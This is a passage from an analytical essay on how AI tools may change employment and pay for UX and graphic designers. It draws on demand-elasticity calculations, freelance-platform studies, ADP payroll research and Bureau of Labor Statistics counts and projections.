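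The evidence from job advertisements is weaker. Webster, in *The UX Designer's Nightmare*, reports that UX adverts on LinkedIn increasingly ask for production-ready prototypes and AI-assisted development, but she doesn't count the adverts. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compares two sets of American job postings six months apart and finds that employers had become more explicit about AI skills. However, Adobe sells AI tools to creative workers, and an AI skill may just mean using an image generator.

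Webster, a UX designer with more than 20 years' experience, thinks the merger is a mistake. A designer who also codes will probably be "averagely competent at both", she writes, and will release insecure or inaccessible code without knowing it. She would rather have a designer and an engineer direct the AI together, which is the cheapest option in the table. Her argument applies equally to engineers who design. It supports keeping specialists, but an employer who has already decided to keep only one could accept everything she says about quality and still choose the engineer.

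People who use these tools tend to describe the merging of roles from the perspective of their own job. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 people who build software by describing what they want to an AI. One designer called AI "a copilot designer or an associate PM" (product manager). Someone who both designs and codes liked having fewer arguments. A product manager said anyone could now change an AI draft, so it was "not really 'my design' anymore". A participant from a large company thought stricter policies and more rigid teams would make such tools hard to adopt there. All 22 had chosen to use the tools, so they are probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

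Product managers are also taking on design work. One quoted in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) uses AI to make interface prototypes of concepts to show users. Another urges colleagues to try it for coding, design and user research, which are their peers' work. Others saw doing their peers' work mainly as a way to be better product managers. *Discernment, Design and AI* (2026) similarly argues that the jobs of designers, engineers and product managers overlap more when everyone can make a demo, but that each still brings different knowledge. It also notes that each group tends to think the others are now unnecessary.

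Designers seem to suspect that they will fare worse than product managers as tasks move between roles. In the Nielsen Norman Group survey of UX practitioners, 65% expected their role to stay important or grow, but designers and researchers felt significantly less secure in their jobs than product managers did. Designers can hold both views, since design could stay important while other people do it. These feelings may reflect past layoffs as much as AI, but they are what one would expect if product managers hold the tasks that are hardest to hand over.

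### Budd's two cases

Budd, a former design founder who now invests in start-ups, describes both outcomes, and even the optimistic one has fewer designers. In that version, AI lets designers act without permission. Someone who used to argue for months about a confusing sign-up page can now build a better one and release it. The strongest designers become something like product leaders, who can discuss prices with the founder in the morning and have a prototype by the evening. Companies need fewer coordinators, since scarce engineering time had made much of the coordination necessary.

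In the pessimistic version, the freedom exposes designers who were better at criticising than at deciding, and who can no longer blame a lack of engineering time. More seriously, AI gives product managers and engineers, who already control the plans and budgets, enough design ability to leave designers out. The remaining designers maintain the component library, tidy up screens that others have decided on, and help with important launches. Budd thinks large technology companies might cut half their designers or more.

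He expects some mixture of the two, depending on whether a company can tell great design from what he calls "plausible design". A plausible screen uses the right components, has decent text and mostly works, so nobody in the meeting objects to it. The same difficulty in judging design makes the clinic underestimate the cost of a design fault. Designers could reduce this problem by measuring the cost, for instance by counting the patients who start to change an appointment online and then phone. That might protect designers' jobs more than arguing that they have better taste, though once the clinic has the count, an agent could use it too.

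### How juniors learn judgement

The optimistic version depends on experienced designers, most of whom began by doing production work. In the agency example, a junior used to get 28 paid hours a project, eight of them spent studying what the senior had learned from patients. The agency saved $680 a project while providing this training, but once AI does the production, the same training costs it $220 a project.

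Several of the people Li and colleagues interviewed worried about what AI will mean for junior designers. One designer said "Junior designers may end up as tool users or prompt crafters", and a product manager thought demand for entry-level staff was already falling, though payroll data are better evidence on that than a manager's impression. Respondents to the Designer Fund and Foundation Capital survey also worried that handing parts of the process to AI would limit how younger designers develop judgement.

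Freelancers may face the problem first, because nobody else is responsible for training them. Rajpal (2026) describes in *From Producing to Validating* how it could develop. Clients start using AI for routine work themselves, then hire freelancers to correct the faults in the results, paying less than they did for original work. A writer who corrects machine drafts all day stops practising writing. When the models improve and clients need fewer corrections, the writer has lost the old skill without gaining a new one.

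Translators have already been through part of this. As machine translation improved, many moved from translating to "post-editing" a machine's draft, which clients pay less for. The lower rate can be unfair, since a fluent mistranslation may take more care to fix than to translate afresh. Professional associations gave translators guidance on rates, but online freelancers have nothing comparable.

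Rajpal's paper is a short position piece for a workshop, based partly on interviews that are still under way, and its two cases are translation and software. It doesn't measure whether anyone's skill declined. A little evidence on learning comes from programming. Webster cites a controlled study in which people who used AI help scored 17% lower on a comprehension test than people who coded by hand. But understanding code is a different skill from judging what patients need.

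Designers may also overrate how much production work teaches judgement. Drawing forty versions of a form is practice in drawing, but to learn whether a form is any good, a junior has to see patients use it, and many juniors in production jobs seldom did. A junior with an agent could build a prototype in a morning and watch three patients try it in the afternoon, which may teach more than a month of resizing. Some participants in Li and colleagues' study also found that AI tools explained unfamiliar code to newcomers as they worked.

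Only checking AI's screens is less promising. A checker sees many more designs than someone who draws them, but usually doesn't find out which of the approved ones failed. Rajpal asks whether clients and platforms could design checking work so that people still learn from it. For designers, the obvious way is to send the test results back to whoever approved the screen.

Employers could also deliberately keep some production work for juniors. *Workflows and Automation* suggests that employers may bundle tasks into jobs because doing one task helps workers learn another. At 20 projects a year, the agency's extra $220 per project comes to $4,400, which is cheap if the junior stays for ten years. If a rival hires the junior away after two, the agency has paid to train a senior designer for the rival. Each agency would therefore prefer that others do the training, and clients who hire freelancers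 by the project have even less reason to pay for it.

Expectations about AI make training designers look like a worse investment. An agency that believes Nielsen's forecast for 2030 is unlikely to start training someone who would be ready in 2032. If most agencies act on the forecast and it proves wrong, experienced designers will be scarce and expensive, and training will become profitable again after a gap of some years.

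In the meantime, other people would be learning. A practice manager who runs a dozen small projects with an agent and hears patients complain about the results gets feedback that trains judgement. So does an engineer who has to fix whatever confused the patients. By the time agencies wanted junior designers again, product managers and engineers might already have much of the experience the agencies were looking for.

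## Whether cheaper design means more design work

If designers keep the tasks that machines leave to people, each project takes less of their time, so they stay fully employed only if clients order more projects or more work on each. Premise 5 is that clients will. The size of this productivity effect depends on how strongly clients respond to lower prices.

### Elasticity and designer hours

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The essay in Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. A new machine lets each worker make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If they buy more than ten times as many at the lower price, it has to hire. Optimists often cite the second case as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons,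 who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

Now suppose AI cuts the designer's time per project by 60% and the price falls in proportion, to 0.4 of what it was. If the elasticity is e, clients order 0.4^(−e) times as many projects, and each takes 0.4 of the old time:

designer hours = 0.4 × 0.4^(−e) = 0.4^(1−e) of the old level

Hours fall to 63% at an elasticity of 0.5, stay the same at 1 and rise to 158% at 1.5.

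But clients seldom buy design by itself. The clinic also pays for engineering, hosting and project management. If design is 30% of the price, a 60% saving on design lowers the price by only 18%, and clients have much less reason to order more. The last column of the table assumes that coding agents save 60% on engineering too, and that engineering is half the price.

| Elasticity | Design is the whole price | Design is 30% of the price | Design is 30%, and engineering (50%) gets cheaper too |
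|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 44% | 55% |
| 1 | 100% | 49% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 158% | 54% | 107% |
| Elasticity needed to keep hours at 100% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

An elasticity of 4.6 would be very high for almost any product. So designers who hope for more work have reason to welcome better coding agents, even though those agents also help engineers work without designers.

Bigger savings on design alone reduce designer hours further. In *Use the AI Transition Period to Transition Your Career*, Nielsen (2025) wants designers to invent new ways of working that make them ten times as productive, and expects smaller teams and fewer people as a result. If design is 30% of the price and the elasticity is 1.5, a tenfold improvement cuts designer hours to 16% of the old level, because even free design can't lower the price by more than 30%. Nielsen doesn't discuss demand, but his conclusion holds only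 if demand grows more slowly than productivity.

The table's figures also depend on clients getting the whole saving. An agency that keeps its old price earns a bigger margin and attracts no new projects, so its designers' hours fall to 40% of their previous level.

More importantly, it assumes that a designer works on every new project. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, the Jevons paradox helps an occupation only if demand is elastic and technology cannot easily substitute for the people in it. At an elasticity of 1.5 in the first column, clients order almost four times as many projects. If they complete three quarters of the additional projects with the tool alone, designer hours fall to 70% of the old level instead of rising to 158%. Designers would have to work on about half of the additional projects to keep their hours at the old level.

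### When better design wins customers

Clients may also spend more on design because it has improved, whatever happens to its price. Take an online furniture shop that keeps $600,000 a year after paying for its goods. Redesigning its checkout takes 400 designer hours, or $24,000, and would bring in 3% more orders, worth $18,000 a year. The shop wants its money back within a year, so it does nothing. With AI, the same 400 hours also pay for tests with shoppers and several rounds of changes, and the new checkout brings in 5% more orders, worth $30,000. The shop now hires a designer for 400 hours it would not otherwise have bought. (All these figures are invented.)

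If a rival shop does the same, some of the shoppers go back, and both shops have to keep paying designers to keep up with each other. This wastes the shops' money but benefits designers, and a fair amount of advertising works the same way. Gans notes that a better service may also draw in people who previously went without it.

The case for hiring a designer weakens if the shop could get most of the gain without one. If an agent working alone would raise orders by 4%, the designer adds only one percentage point, which is worth $6,000, and costs $24,000. Quality keeps designers in work where customers notice the difference between a good design and a plausible one. A clinic with a waiting list has little financial reason to hire a designer, because it earns nothing extra from a better booking page.

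### Weavers, steelworkers and bank tellers

Demand has sometimes grown enough to more than offset very large savings in labour. Bessen (2015) describes how power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of factory weavers rose. Mills must therefore have made roughly fifty times as much cloth or more.

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, followed the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. Jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more, until further productivity gains began to reduce them. He attributes this to the elasticity of demand, which was high at first and fell as buyers had their needs met. When shirts get cheaper, someone with one shirt buys another, but someone with twenty probably doesn't.

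The same thing could happen to websites. Imagine a town with 1,000 businesses, where the price of a website falls in step with the designer hours it takes:

| Price of a website | Businesses that buy one | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 | 200 | $1,000,000 |
| $1,000 | 900 | $900,000 |
| $500 | 950 | $475,000 |

Designer hours double when the price first halves, but end up slightly below where they started once nearly every business has a site. A designer who saw only the first halving would have good reason to believe premise 5, though it fails by the last halving. Ordinary small-business websites may already be near the bottom of such a table. Custom tools for a single team are probably closer to the top, since few teams could ever afford them.

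Optimists usually cite the example of bank tellers. According to Bessen's 2015 article, cash machines helped reduce the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Running a branch became cheaper, banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, and the number of tellers did not fall. Those two figures alone imply 7% fewer urban tellers, however, since 13/20 × 1.43 is 0.93. Banks also expanded because Congress made it easier in 1994 to open branches in other states.

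Teller employment later declined, and Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates the turn to about 2010, when mobile banking spread. Cash machines had automated one of the teller's tasks, but phones removed most of the reason to go to the bank. The share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Teller employment has dropped by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. In *Tellers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects another 13% fall by 2035, as branches close and machines take on more of the work inside them.

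Schickling thinks today's AI models resemble the cash machine more than the phone. That seems right for an agent that draws screens in Figma, but it only describes today's models, and bank tellers could have made the same claim in 2005 about the technology they had then.

Bessen writes that desktop publishing led to fewer typographers but more graphic designers, and the web and then smartphones created demand for new kinds of designer. In each case, software made layouts cheaper to produce, but a person still had to make them.

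### Many more apps, hardly more downloads

The number of new apps has shot up since AI tools made it possible to build an app by describing it. In *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026), Tilley reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that new releases on Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. Sellers (2026) reports in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* that the pace doubled in the first half of 2026, with about 560,000 new releases. If the second half matches the first, 2026 will have about a quarter more new releases than 2016.

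However, downloads rose by just 2% in the same six months, as Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*. Many of the new apps must have almost no users, so they earn almost nothing that could pay a designer. Their makers may not want one anyway. TechSpot (2026) attributes the surge in new apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience, who use tools that generate a whole app, including its screens, from a written request.

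Professional developers show a milder version of the same pattern. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarises estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The amount of design work probably follows releases more closely than commits. If it grew by 30% and each piece took 60% less designer time, designers' total hours would fall to 52% of the old level.

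Some of the new software also replaces products that designers at other companies worked on. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make the tool with coding agents. In a separate survey of developers who build software in-house, 77% made small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team, neither of which usually involves a designer. National spending hasn't shown a shift away from buying software so far. Purchases of packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025.

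### Do new clients hire designers?

No central store counts websites, so the best evidence on small clients comes from the marketplaces where they hire freelancers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job posts from the first halves of 2025 and 2026 on Upwork, one of the largest of these marketplaces.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year (percentage points) |
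|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| Mobile development | 7.81% | +2.27 |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 |
| Product design | 0.61% | +0.10 |

Web and mobile design lost about 12% of its share, while mobile development gained about 40%, so clients wanted more apps built but not correspondingly more design. A weaker market for websites may be part of the reason, since web development lost 1.98 points. Graphic design's share barely changed. Product design grew from a tiny base, and the category may include physical goods.

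OpenAI and Upwork, the companies behind the study, both benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers complement each other, and Chin and colleagues find some support for it. Fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher on posts that involve AI than on other posts in the same category and month, perhaps because clients who still hire are commissioning broader projects. But the figure compares announced budgets, which may differ from what clients paid, and it covers every kind of work on the site.

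Shares don't measure total business, which has been shrinking on both Upwork and Fiverr. Malo and colleagues report that in the latest quarter the value of work on Upwork was 3.6% lower than a year earlier and the number of active clients 4.1% lower. On Fiverr, a rival known for small fixed-price jobs, active buyers fell by 21.9% and marketplace revenue by 15.5%, while spending per buyer rose. One would expect this if the smallest clients now do the work themselves with AI and the larger ones stay. Fiverr's managers blamed AI in part, along with a fall in traffic to the site. Neither company's figures separate design from other work such as writing and programming.

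### An unknown number

There is no good estimate of the elasticity of demand for design work. The App Store figures reflect demand for making apps, not demand for designers. The marketplace figures count posts but don't record how the price of a comparable design has changed. Over the same period, AI changed both the quality and the price of cheap design, and companies cut or raised their budgets for other reasons. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) likewise calls it an open empirical question whether cheaper production of software in general will expand total demand more than proportionally.

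A marketplace could learn a good deal about how demand responds to price by giving randomly chosen clients a discount on design projects and counting how many more they ordered. But this would measure the response to a 10 or 20% discount in one year, and designers need to know the response to a 60% fall over several. The response surely also differs by kind of work. A bakery won't buy a second logo just because logos are cheaper, but an advertiser who used to commission five versions of a banner might take five hundred and have an AI agent make nearly all of them.

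The limited evidence on small clients leans against premise 5, since they seem to be producing more design while hiring fewer designers. There is little evidence on large companies, because their designers are on salaries and no marketplace records what they work on.

### If AI agents use the software

All of this assumes that people will keep using screens. Nielsen has forecast that AI agents will use websites and apps on people's behalf, so far fewer interfaces will be needed. A patient would ask an assistant to find an appointment on Thursday and never see the clinic's booking page. AI would then remove much of the need for designers' work, as mobile banking did for bank tellers, rather than automate only some of their tasks, as cash machines did.

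One reply is that AI is leading to more apps. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* reports a 60% rise in releases across Apple's and Google's stores in the first quarter of 2026, despite earlier speculation that agents would replace many apps. This reply is weak because releases measure the activity of app makers rather than demand from users. Flat downloads suggest that users are neither abandoning apps nor asking for more.

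A better one is that the decline would be slow. As long as some patients book for themselves, the clinic needs every screen, however few people see it. The tellers are a rough guide. Their numbers have fallen by less than a third, while the share of customers who rely mainly on branches has fallen by three quarters. But the clinic would stop improving the app long before it dropped it. Suppose a better cancellation page costs $9,000 and is worth $2 a year for each patient who uses the app. With 10,000 patients, it pays for itself in the first year. If 7,000 of them switch to an assistant, it brings in only $6,000 a year, and the clinic leaves the old page alone.

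People will also want to see some things for themselves. Few would buy a sofa without looking at it, and most would want to check the date before an AI assistant cancelled a medical scan. Somebody has to design how the assistant presents the choices, when it must stop and ask, and how the patient undoes a mistake. These UX problems are harder than designing another booking form.

But solving these problems would take few people. The company that makes the assistant could design one way of confirming an appointment and use it for every clinic in the country, whereas today each clinic or its software supplier pays for its own. Shops and brands that compete on how they look have a reason to resist this and keep customers on their own pages, but most clinics don't.

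## What has happened to designers' employment and pay

Image generators reached the public in 2022, so researchers now have more than four years of job posts, payrolls and official counts to check for an effect on designers. They looked first at freelance platforms, where clients hire by the project and can stop within a week. A company with salaried designers has to lay them off or wait for them to leave.

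### Freelancers after the first image generators

Job posts of nearly every kind were falling in 2022 and 2023, so a drop in design posts does little by itself to show that AI was the cause. To separate the two, economists use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in jobs that a new technology affects with the change in similar jobs it doesn't affect. They use the second change to estimate what would have happened to the first group anyway, and attribute only the difference to the technology.

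*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) uses nearly 1.4 million job posts from a large unnamed platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023, to compare design work with data entry, audio services and video services. After DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out, the average number of posts fell by about 30% for graphic design and about 14% for the comparison group. If graphic design had followed the comparison group, it would have kept 86% of its posts rather than 70%, so its relative fall was about 19%. The full statistical model gives a relative fall of 18.5% for graphic design, 15.6% for 3D modelling and 17% for image work as a whole.

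The 17% figure depends heavily on how one averages. Over the same period, graphic design rose from 22.2% to 24.3% of the posts in the sample, because the shares of writing and software fell, and the three comparison jobs together rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. By total posts, graphic design therefore lost only about 1% relative to them. The 17% seems to come from weighting small and large countries equally, and from giving audio services, about 1% of posts, the same weight as data entry. Clients in many small markets may have cut back sharply while the largest markets hardly changed. Video work was also growing fast for unrelated reasons, which makes any job compared with it look worse.

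*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022, freelancers who offered design, image editing or art started 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to those in less affected work. The average freelancer in the data made about $200 a month on the platform, so the loss came to roughly $10 a month.

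That estimate has only a few months of data from before April 2022, a short period for checking that the two groups had been moving together. A second test, comparing freelancers with their own results a year earlier, gave similar or larger losses. The data also come from profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they leave out anyone who had given up and closed their account.

Among freelancers in image work, those with higher past earnings lost more. Hui and colleagues write that each extra 1% of past earnings went with a further 3.3% fall in monthly income, but this can't be literally true, because a designer who had earned 50% more than a colleague would have lost more than their entire income. The 3.3% fall more plausibly goes with past earnings about 2.7 times as high, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. Several of the study's other measures of quality showed no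 clear difference.

*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by the same researchers, suggests that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. The best-paid freelancers also kept charging high prices. This is a problem for premise 3, since one might expect the designers with the strongest records to have the judgement that AI lacks. But a high rating on Upwork may reflect fast, reliable production of whatever the client ordered, which is the part of the work that image generators copied.

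*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect on image work, but large losses in writing and other work that language models can do.

| | Demirci and colleagues | Hui and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Posts, by country and week | Jobs and earnings of each freelancer | Posts, by type of work and month |
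| Comparison group | Data entry, audio and video services | Occupations that image tools affect less | Work that language models affect less |
| Period | July 2021 to July 2023 | January 2022 to April 2023 | September 2021 to November 2022; then to August 2023 |
| Change in image work | −17% | −2.1% jobs, −5.2% earnings | −0.2%, then −5.2%; neither clearly different from zero |

The first estimate by Liu and colleagues covers only the five months between the release of public image generators and that of ChatGPT, when few clients had tried the image generators. The second is of the change in posts after ChatGPT made AI famous. Allowing for chance, that change could be anywhere from an 11% fall to a 1% rise. The range excludes the 17% but includes a 2% fall, so "no effect" here means that the study could not have detected a small effect.

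Even the 17% and the 2.1% don't necessarily conflict. If posts fell by 17% and 15% of designers left the platform, those who stayed would have lost only about 2% of their jobs on average, and Hui and colleagues' data would cover only those who stayed. The safest reading of the three studies together seems to be a modest fall in demand for freelance image work, but its size depends on choices about weights and comparison groups on which reasonable people could differ.

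All three studies end by August 2023, long before an agent could draw an editable screen in Figma. They measure what happened when clients could get a passable picture for free, so their findings are more relevant to illustration and logo work than to designing the clinic's app.

### Logos for one dollar

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, including 11 who worked in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI in their own work, and seven said it was replacing freelance work. One said his community used to have an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three.

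Clients could push prices down without using AI. When one freelancer asked why an offer was so low, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too". Other freelancers said that clients now bring an AI-made draft and pay a person only to rework it. Hasan calls this an "adoption bind", in which each freelancer adopts AI to stay competitive, but once they all have it, the price of a job falls along with the time it takes.

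The interviews show how prices can fall, but not how often. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, 25 were students, and all reported what clients had said from memory. The freelancer with the logo story blamed inexperienced competitors first, then AI and template services such as Canva. Hasan presents the bind as something for others to test and suggests tracking the prices that clients offer for the same kind of task over time.

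### Young workers on American payrolls

A freelance job posting is often for a single task, such as one logo. Brookings points out that a salaried employee also answers emails, attends meetings and manages people, so AI can take over part of the job without eliminating it. If that is right, salaried designers should feel the effects later than freelancers, and the first sign may be unfilled vacancies.

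The best evidence of this kind comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed young workers kept pace, every 100 jobs they held in 2022 would have become 110, but only 89 remained, a shortfall of 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap is widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

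Most of the shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. Employment has been flat or has grown where people use AI mainly as a helper. Base pay has hardly moved. The researchers also find that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge one can write down and teach, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

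The study gives separate results for software developers and customer service staff, but not for designers. Interface designers probably belong in one of the exposed groups, given their high exposure score, but the 19% is an average over many kinds of office work. A company may treat a junior designer differently from a junior bookkeeper. The sample leaves out freelancers and part-timers, and few of its firms have under ten employees, so it misses most small studios.

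Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several weaknesses themselves:

- The gap shrinks when they take account of how much education an occupation requires. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so something else may have hurt young graduates in general. It could also be that AI does its damage through exactly the kind of knowledge that graduates bring.
- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already moving differently before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
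- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Another problem is the change in method. Earlier versions led with a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm, and gave gaps of 13% and then 16%. The August 2026 version leads with the simple comparison. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' short account of the update, says that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but now depend more on the model's setup. A sceptic could reasonably ask how much of the 19% comes from differences between shrinking and growing firms.

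The payroll findings can be reconciled with those from Upwork, where established freelancers lost most, because employers and Upwork clients face different choices. An Upwork client chooses again for each job, so an expensive freelancer loses work as soon as a cheaper one using AI can do nearly as well. An employer already has its senior designers, knows what they can do, and would have to pay to let them go. It saves money more easily by not replacing a junior who leaves, even though that cuts off the supply of future seniors. Liu and colleagues add that skilled freelancers adapt better in one respect, since those with higher ratings and earnings per bid accounted for most of the shift towards programming work after ChatGPT came out.

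### What the official counts show

The number of graphic designers on US employers' payrolls fell by 7.7%, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025, according to Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026), which compiles data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total employment rose by 0.8% over the same year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Combined employment in the 18 occupations that the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the healthcare boom, it fell by 1.6%, as the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports.

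| | Graphic designers | Web and digital interface designers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 197,830 | 113,330 |
| Median pay, May 2024 | $61,300 | $98,090 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $62,960 | $104,000 |
| Change in pay after inflation, 2015 to 2025 | −1.2% | +17.8% |
| Projected change in jobs, 2024 to 2034 | +2.1% | +7.0% |

Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* gives the pay figures for May 2024. Over the following year, graphic designers' pay rose by 2.7%, about as fast as prices, and interface designers' pay rose by 6%. The gap between the two had also widened over the previous decade, though by less than the table shows. The 2015 statistics had no "web and digital interface designer" occupation, so the bureau's mapping uses web developers for that year, and the 17.8% partly compares two different jobs.

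Median pay in a shrinking occupation can hold steady even when the remaining workers' pay is falling, if the people who leave are mostly low-paid. If a studio has five designers who earn $40,000, $50,000, $62,000, $75,000 and $90,000, the median is $62,000. If the lowest-paid one leaves and the studio doesn't replace them, the median rises by 10% to $68,500, although nobody has had a raise. Adobe suspects something similar among film and video editors, whose numbers fell by 11.3% in the same year while their median pay rose by 6.3%. If the job losses in graphic design were mostly among juniors, the pay of a typical remaining designer may have fallen after inflation, but the published medians don't show whether it did.

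The one-year fall is also uncertain, because the bureau pools several years of employer surveys for each estimate and does not design the estimates for tracking change from year to year. The count excludes the self-employed, so a designer who leaves a job to freelance drops out of it. O\*NET's 2024 figure of 265,900 graphic designers comes from a separate series that includes the self-employed. Some employers may also have retitled graphic designers as digital designers, which would move them into the digital designer count though their work stayed much the same. But these problems would have to be large to explain a fall of more than 16,000 jobs.

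The gap between the two occupations is hard to reconcile with exposure scores, because interface designers have done better despite having about the highest exposure a job can have. This may be partly because their work includes more research, testing and negotiation, which would support premises 2 and 3, and partly because companies have kept moving their spending from print to screens, as they have for 25 years.

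### The newest projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August 2026, forecasts that total American employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. The release also introduced categories that rank occupations by how exposed they are to AI, in theory and in observed use. The bureau's handbook entry, *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, lists 220,100 jobs in 2025 for interface designers and web developers together, with median pay of $99,520.

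The 2024–34 projections show 5,600 more graphic designers and 9,000 more interface designers by 2034. O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists the increase for interface designers as a rise from 128,900 to 137,900. The projected ten-year increase for graphic designers is about a third of the number of payroll jobs lost between May 2024 and May 2025.

The bureau has lowered its growth forecast for web developers and digital designers twice. Its 2022–32 edition expected 16% growth, a figure that CareerFitter's *Web Developer or Digital Designer* still quotes. The forecast fell to 8% a year later, according to My Future's *Web Developers*, and to 7% the year after that. For graphic designers, the 2022–32 edition expected jobs to rise from 270,900 to 279,800, as O\*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* shows, but by 2024 there were 265,900. The forecasts have so far been too optimistic,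 so the 7% figure doesn't prove that UX design is safe.

The bureau also expects about 20,000 openings a year for graphic designers, but less than 3% of them would come from growth, which is projected to add 5,600 jobs over ten years, or 560 a year. The rest arise when someone retires or changes career. Employers can choose not to fill those vacancies, which is how companies have reduced the number of young workers in the ADP data.

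### Job advertisements and employers' plans

Adobe's June 2026 study of job advertisements cannot show whether hiring of creative professionals grew, because its two counts came from different sources, which would give different totals even on the same day. The study found 8% more postings for creative professionals in April 2026 than in September 2025. Adobe takes this as a sign that AI is redistributing creative work and not replacing the people who do it, a conclusion in which the company also has an interest. The first count, about 10,500, came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. The second, about 11,300, came from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source also undermines the finding that larger employers' share of postings grew from 64% to 69%.

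The study's interviews are more useful. Several creative workers said they were producing fewer social media posts because clients now generate their own, while demand for expensive advertising work held steady. Some clients accepted work that respondents called "AI mid", meaning acceptable but unremarkable. These accounts fit the pattern on Fiverr, where small buyers are disappearing and the remaining buyers spend more.

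Chinese job advertisements point in a similar direction. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe employers asking less for skills that AI can easily supply, including documentation and design, and more for creativity and problem-solving. This is different from a fall in the number of designers. An employer that stops listing "layout" may still hire a designer and expect AI to produce the layouts.

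The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* for 2025 surveyed 1,000 employers with more than 14 million workers in 55 countries. Creative Boom's *It's official* reports that graphic design ranked 11th among the jobs expected to decline fastest over the next five years, though the Forum's previous report had classed it as moderately growing. UI and UX design ranked eighth among the fastest-growing jobs. Employers rated AI's ability to replace creative thinking as low or very low, but had more confidence in its ability to do design and user-experience tasks.

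It seems odd that employers expect AI to do more UX work and also expect to hire more UX designers. Both can be true if cheaper design leads companies to want much more of it, which is premise 5. Respondents may also not have considered the two questions together. Their answers are plans, made before agents could work inside Figma. A rank also doesn't show how many jobs are involved, because a small occupation can grow quickly without hiring many people.

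Graphic design is doing worse than interface and UX design in both the ranking and the American counts. The Forum's employers expect graphic design to decline, while the bureau projected slight growth. So far, the 7.7% fall in a single year supports the employers' forecast.

### Other possible causes

AI arrived during an unusual few years for hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a briefing by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, covers the main explanations other than AI.

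Rising interest rates are the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Software companies pay for new products largely with investors' money, and when that money gets more expensive, they start fewer products and need fewer designers. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. AI was also not very capable in 2022. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such factors, the fall among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024.

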